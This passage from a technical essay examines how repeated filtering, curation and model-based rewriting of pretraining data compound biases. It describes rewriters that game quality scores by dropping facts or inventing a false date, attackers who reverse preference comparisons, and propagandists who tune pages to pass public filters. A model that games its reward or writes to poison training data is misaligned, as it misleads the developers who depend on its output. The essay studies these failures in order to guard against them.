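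Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round it made 50,000 images, and they used a reward to select 2,500 to keep. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not designed to favor any class, but the mix of classes still grew more uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Small biases in a text filter could compound in the same way. If a group's writing passed 10 percent less often than average in every round, its share would fall to 35 percent of the original after ten rounds.

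### Mixing in real data

Real data changes the outcome. Suppose that curated output makes up a fraction m of each round's training data, and unselected real data makes up the rest. Ferbach and colleagues show that if m is below 1/K, the divergence from the real data never exceeds

log₂ ((1 − m)/(1 − mK)) bits,

however many rounds follow. With four choices and one fifth curated output, the limit is 2 bits, the same as for a single filter that keeps a quarter of the pool. The average reward still ends up higher than in the real data. When they trained on one third curated images and two thirds real ones, the reward rose and then leveled off, and the classes stayed roughly balanced.

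This protection depends on the human-written pages entering the mix without selection, so a developer who passes them through the same filter as the machine-written pages doesn't have it.

### Hostile choices and competing tastes

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025), some of the people choosing samples are attackers who work for a rival company and pick by a different reward. The outcome depends on the covariance of the two rewards over the model's current output, which is positive if the attackers tend to pick the samples that ordinary users like. The users' average reward still climbs to its maximum if the covariance stays positive, but may fall if it is negative.

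In an experiment on CIFAR-10, users liked airplanes most and had a fixed order of preference for the other classes. When their comparisons were honest, the generator made more and more airplanes. When attackers reversed a carefully chosen 20 percent of the comparisons, it mostly made the three least popular classes. Mixing in real images limited the drift by pulling the output back toward the real distribution, but it didn't move the output toward what users preferred.

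A quality filter resembles the extreme case in which the second reward makes every choice, with the score as that reward and true quality as the users'. With large K, quality then changes in each round by

Cov[e^r, e^s] / E[e^s],

where s is the score, so it improves only while score and quality go together in the model's current output. A score can track quality well across the whole web and badly among the texts that several rounds of selection have left. In that case nobody has to attack the loop for quality to start falling.

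Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that also train on each other's output. They prove that the pair settles into a stable state if each round includes enough real data. But more curation doesn't always bring a model closer to its own users' preferences. In one experiment, users of one image generator preferred warm colors and users of the other preferred cool ones. Half of the training data was real and half was curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the first generator's 8,000 training images. This raised its reward when at most 30 percent of its synthetic images came from the other generator, but lowered it when the share was higher, because many of the added images reflected the other group's taste.

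The web is closer to this setting than to a single model training on itself, because many companies' models write pages and each developer filters the mixture by a different idea of quality. The theory assumes simple loss functions that language models don't have, and the experiment used small images, so neither gives an estimate of how strong these effects are for text.

### Writing for the score

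These loops choose among whatever a model happens to write. Reinforcement learning can push a model to write whatever scores highest. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, trained small language models of 1 and 4 billion parameters to rewrite web pages for use in pretraining. The reward is

3 × (rise in quality score) + meaning kept + structure kept + length kept.

Each of the last three terms is 1 if the rewritten page meets that term's condition and 0 otherwise. The conditions are that the page's meaning is close enough to the original's by a similarity measure, that a language model judges the format to be the same, and that the page is at most 1.25 times as long as the original. The quality score comes from DataMan's classifier, which imitates GPT-4's ratings of pages on Peng and colleagues' criteria.

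Yu and Xiong also tried the DCLM classifier as the quality part of the reward. The table compares the two scores in that role and in selecting data. For selection, they used each score to choose 7.2 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters. The results are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Score | Test average when it selects pages | What happened when it was the reward |
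|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 28.6 | The score quickly reached a high value, and the rewriter adopted an academic tone |
| DataMan | 25.6 | The score rose steadily, and so did the measures of meaning and structure |
| None (random pages) | 25.0 | Not applicable |

The DCLM score was better for selecting pages but worse as a target for training a model to rewrite them. One of the original pages lists five facts about Gallipoli, including the year of the attack, the name of the campaign and the number of dead from each of five countries or groups. The model trained on the DCLM score turned it into a paragraph that begins "The text outlines five significant facts regarding Gallipoli". The paragraph mentions "a detailed account of the casualties" but omits the figures, the year and the campaign's name.

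A filter that only selects pages needs a score that correlates with quality among existing pages. A score used as a target for rewriting must also be hard to raise without improving the text. People who write "furthermore" and "historical context" on the web are usually explaining something, so a filter that counts such words finds explanations. A rewriting model can add the words without the explanation, and then they no longer indicate one. This failure is called causal Goodhart, and it is especially easy to cause when the classifier averages over words and word pairs.

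DataMan's score was harder to exploit, but not safe by itself. When the researchers removed the three terms for faithfulness, the score rose sharply while similarity to the original fell. The Gallipoli page became an essay with details not in the original, including a start date of May 19, 1915, although the landings began on April 25. Models with 400 million parameters trained on a mix that included such rewritten pages averaged 19.5, compared with 21.7 with the full reward. The researchers also tried a third candidate for the quality score, an estimate of how much training on a text helps with other tasks, but the rewriter never found a reliable way to raise it and ended up leaving pages alone.

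With the full reward, adding the rewritten pages raised average test scores by a relative 3.7 to 14.5 percent, depending on the size of the trained model. The faithfulness terms limit how far the rewritten text can move from what a person wrote, much as real data limits drift in a loop. But these terms are also proxies, and the similarity measure could miss a changed date or number.

Yu and Xiong then ran the DCLM classifier over the rewritten pages and kept the top tenth. Almost two thirds of the pages they kept were rewrites of pages that had failed the filter. They argue that the higher DCLM scores can't come from overfitting, because the rewriter learned from DataMan's score instead. But their own experiment showed how easily a rewriter can raise the DCLM score without improving the text, so the test results are better evidence that the pages improved.

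One page that moved up was an interview question about shifting a binary number, with an answer that began "i THINK". It rose from the 5th percentile of DCLM scores to the 98th. The new version gives the same correct answer with fuller reasoning and without the hesitation. A filter would have dropped the original page. The rewriter kept the information but replaced the person's voice with a synthetic one, so a model trained on the result learns the fact in that synthetic voice.

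### Filtering a corpus with successive models

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes filtering a corpus repeatedly, without any new text, to remove harmful content rather than low-quality text. A developer trains a model on the whole corpus and has it score every document for harm according to a written set of principles. The developer then deletes the documents that score too high, trains a new model on the rest, and repeats. Unlike a second pass with a fixed filter, each round can remove more text because the scoring model has changed. Young expects the first model to catch slurs and open incitement to violence, and suggests that later models, trained on cleaner text, may recognize subtler cases.

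The process has to stop, because each round can only remove documents from a finite set. Young calls the end point a self-consistent corpus, meaning that a model trained on it would reject none of its documents. An empty corpus is self-consistent, and so is a corpus of propaganda if models trained on it would not reject propaganda. Young acknowledges that the result guarantees consistency but not agreement with human values.

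The paper also calculates how fast harmful content would disappear. If each round removes a fraction p of what remains, (1 − p)^n is left after n rounds. At p = 80%, three rounds leave 0.8%. Young says this needs only a filter of constant quality. But an unchanged filter would remove nothing on its second pass, so each new model has to catch much of what all the earlier ones missed. If the models all miss the same kind of content, the amount of it never shrinks.

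Maini and colleagues suspected that their model, trained only on safe pages, never learned to recognize harmful ones. If this happens more generally, successive models might even get worse at filtering. Young considers this possibility but argues that overtly harmful text would look abnormal to a model trained on clean data. That seems plausible for slurs, but less so for a calm, well-written page that gives dangerous advice.

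Young's bound on the loss of useful text has a similar weakness. It limits the share of useful documents lost to the share of harmful documents removed, multiplied by the fraction of useful documents that are also harmful. This holds if the filter deletes only harmful documents and doesn't delete the useful ones among them at a higher rate than the rest. Real filters don't meet these conditions, and their mistakes compound over repeated rounds. A filter that wrongly deleted 10 percent of the good documents in each round would leave 59 percent of them after five rounds.

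Instead of deleting documents, a proposed variant changes how often each one appears, based on how often the current model ranks it above other documents. Young suggests that this may be gentler on documents that are both useful and dangerous. It is gentler in any one round, but Ferbach and colleagues' loop also reaches the top score by repeatedly multiplying by a preference, so the number of rounds still matters.

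A clear practical advantage of the proposal is that people can read the resulting corpus. Reviewers could sample its documents and estimate how many are unacceptable, whereas nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters that way. They would also need to sample the rejected documents to find useful ones that had been removed.

No published experiment appears to have tried the full procedure on text. Young, who has no means of pretraining models, calls for others to run it. In the nearest precedent, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match images with their captions, starting from 11.5 million unfiltered pairs from the web. After each round of training, the model scored every pair by how well the caption fitted the image, and the next round gave double weight to the best-scoring 30 or 40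 percent. The resulting models beat both those trained on all the pairs and those trained on pairs chosen by an existing OpenAI model.

This method differs from Young's in ways that probably account for part of its success. It never deletes a pair, so a hard example that an early model misjudges can regain its weight later. Each round also starts again from the full dataset, so with 30 percent selected, a pair's share grows by a factor of at most 2/1.3, or about 1.5, no matter how many rounds the researchers run. Nicolicioiu and colleagues kept the full dataset in the mix because they feared that a model trained only on its own selections would converge on a biased set of easy examples.

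### Loops in current training pipelines

Developers already use one generation of models to choose training text for the next. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), Meta trained a quality classifier for Llama 3 on ratings from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This is one step of the kind of process Young describes, though it selects for quality and apparently wasn't part of a planned series.

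Many developers also rewrite pages with a model, as Su and colleagues did for Nemotron-CC. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports that filtering code by a language model's ratings raised scores on two programming tests by less than a point over filtering with a program that checks code for errors. Rewriting the code took 22 percent more compute than rating it and improved the results far more, so the developers dropped the ratings. With *RePro*, training the smallest rewriter and processing 72 billion tokens took 727 GPU hours, compared with 63,360 for an earlier method that used a 70-billion-parameter model.

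Rewriting a page once doesn't create a loop, because the rewriting model doesn't learn from the result. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a method developed at Meta that splits pretraining documents into pieces of 128 tokens. For each piece, a finished model writes an improved version, and the model in training writes several attempts of its own. A judge model then compares all of these with the original text. In one version of the method, the model in training learns from whichever text the judge rates highest. At first this is usually the original or the finished model's rewrite, but the new model's own attempts start to be rated highest as it improves.

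This method selects from a model's own output, with a judge's rating as the reward. Human text is included only as a competitor, so it doesn't limit the model's drift as the unselected real data does in Ferbach and colleagues' bound. Tan and colleagues expect the finished model to come typically from an earlier round of the same cycle. The published experiments cover one round, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and fixed judges. The relative improvements over standard pretraining were 36.2 percent in factual accuracy and 18.5 percent in safety. The judge needed further training because it tended to prefer continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the preceding text, a bias that several rounds would have strengthened.

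### Machine-written pages and the next crawl

A looser loop runs through the web itself. Models trained on filtered text write pages, crawlers collect them, and the next developer filters the mixture. Suppose that a fraction m of the pool consists of samples from the previous model, that people wrote the rest, and that every developer keeps the same fraction k by the same score. If the previous model's texts are at most c times as common as in human writing, then the next model's are at most (1 − m + mc)/k times as common. When m is smaller than k, this limit settles over many rounds at

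(1 − m)/(k − m).

A single filter with a keep rate of 9 percent can make a feature of the text at most about 11 times as common. If 5 percent of the pool is machine-written, the limit over any number of rounds is about 24 times. If the machine-written share is larger than the keep rate, the feature can become more common each round until the model writes nothing else.

Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24 percent of pages would contain AI text in August 2026, well above FineWeb-Edu's keep rate. Their estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters of extractable text, so it should be close to the share among pages that a text filter would process from a new crawl. This doesn't mean the web will collapse into one style, because developers use different filters and publishers choose what to post. Developers also usually combine many snapshots, including some from before chatbots,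 which lowers the machine-written share. Many of the counted pages are human writing that a model only edited. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer who strictly filters only recent crawls can no longer rely on the fixed cap that a single filter provides.

### Writers who adapt to filters

People might also change how they write so that their pages pass the filter. Publishers have long filled pages with keywords for search engines, so some will clearly write for a scoring program when a high score brings visitors. Passing a training filter brings no visitors, and writers rarely learn whether a page passed. People who want to influence what future models say, such as propagandists and advertisers, have the most to gain.

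They would not find it difficult. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is public, so anyone can score a draft and revise it, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment showed that changing only the style gets some pages through. Training *RePro*'s smallest rewriter took 29 GPU hours, and someone with no interest in accuracy could leave out the faithfulness terms.

No published study appears to have measured whether writers are already doing this. Researchers who generate text have begun to check it against filters. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) runs human-written and machine-written comments through standard pretraining filters to judge whether developers would keep them as training data. The paper uses the filters only to measure the comments. If researchers chose a generation method because its text scored well on the filters, they would be selecting for the score before any crawl collected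 the pages.
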